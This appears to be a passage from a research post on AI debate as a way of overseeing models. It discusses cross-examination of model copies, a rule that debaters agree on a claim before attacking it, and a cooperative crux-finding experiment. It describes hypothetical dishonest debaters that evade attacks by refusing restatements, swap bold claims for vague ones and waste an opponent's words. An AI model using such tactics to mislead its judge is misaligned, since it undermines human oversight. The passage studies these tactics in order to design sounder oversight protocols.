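Training could be unstable too. A debater would benefit from giving answers its opponent can't predict, but all of its copies have to give the same answer. Since the opponent may be a copy of the same model, whatever helps the debater's copies coordinate may also help the opponent predict their answer. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium.

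The evidence that cross-examination works is thin. Barnes and colleagues say it seemed promising in several debates, but they don't report accuracy with and without it. Their debaters were people, who can't be copied, so the researchers had to approximate the rule. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could go back to the relevant round, have the opponent commit to a meaning, and replay the debate from there. This relied on both sides acting in good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep going back.

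Language models are much easier to copy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, notes that developers can question the same model again after removing earlier messages from its context. To recreate a debater from round one, they would keep the transcript up to that point and delete the rest. However, no published trial appears to have had language-model debaters question earlier copies of each other.

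In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questioned another to find factual errors in its claims. This substantially improved detection, though mistakes in the examiner's logic could lead to wrong decisions. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has a cross-examination stage in which models challenge a position using a list of strategies, such as arguing that a definition is too broad. The instructions for this stage don't mention questioning an earlier copy of the debater, so a debater could still choose what it meant after seeing the challenge.

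Even with an accurate account of what A meant, B could still ask only about A's weakest argument. This is an example of the freedom that Holland and colleagues describe.

### Agreeing on the claim before attacking it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a rule that he credited to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. Before criticising a view, a critic should restate it so clearly and fairly that the person who holds it would be grateful. Developers could adapt this rule for AI debate by replacing gratitude with a requirement that the debaters agree on the wording.

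In the drug debate, B would first restate A's claim in up to 30 words. A would accept the restatement or replace it with a correction of the same length. B could then attack only the agreed version, which the judge would see above B's speech. If B wrote that "the drug does nothing for younger patients", A could change this to "the trial did not show whether the drug helps younger patients". A would have fixed the technical error before B's attack, so the judge wouldn't have to spot it.

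If each debater restated one claim in each of the last two rounds, the agreed restatements would add at most 120 words to a 900-word transcript. The debate would also need an extra exchange before each speech in those rounds.

A debater could abuse the right to refuse a restatement. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater could reject "the total displacement increases" and then reject "only the ice's displacement increases", so that the attack never starts. A debater could also replace a bold claim with one that is almost impossible to attack, such as changing "the drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 60" to "the drug may help some patients over 60", and then go back to the bold version when arguing for its answer.

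A debate could limit this by allowing a single correction, after which A's wording is final. The judge would see the final wording beside A's original sentence, and B could argue that the two conflict or that the new version no longer supports A's answer. If the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate chose either meaning, the honest debater would know which step to attack. If the new wording was still ambiguous, the honest debater could cross-examine a copy of the dishonest debater about it.

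B could also abuse the rule by writing bad restatements to make A waste words on corrections. To discourage this, restatements could count towards B's word limit and corrections could be exempt from A's. B could also restate a weak argument perfectly and ignore the strong one, and A would have no grounds to object to the wording. Letting A choose which argument B must address would prevent that.

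No AI debate study appears to have tested this protocol. Debaters may not do this unless the rules require it, since Younis found that accurate restatements brought speakers no significant gain in trust or persuasion. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a simpler rule. Debaters had to quote every point they disagreed with and address it directly, and they were warned of a penalty for making new arguments without engaging with the opponent's. Quoting is quicker than negotiating a restatement, but it doesn't settle what an ambiguous phrase means.

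*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which replaced debate with cooperation. Two models that had given different answers looked for the "crux", the point on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

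This is weak evidence for the restatement rule. Each model identified the crux without needing the other to approve its description. The models could also change their answers, which the debaters couldn't, so much of the improvement may have come from stronger models agreeing on the right answer before the judge had to choose. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models would generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say both methods would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. To test the rule itself, researchers would have to keep the debaters on opposing sides, reward them for winning, and change only whether they must agree on a claim before attacking it.
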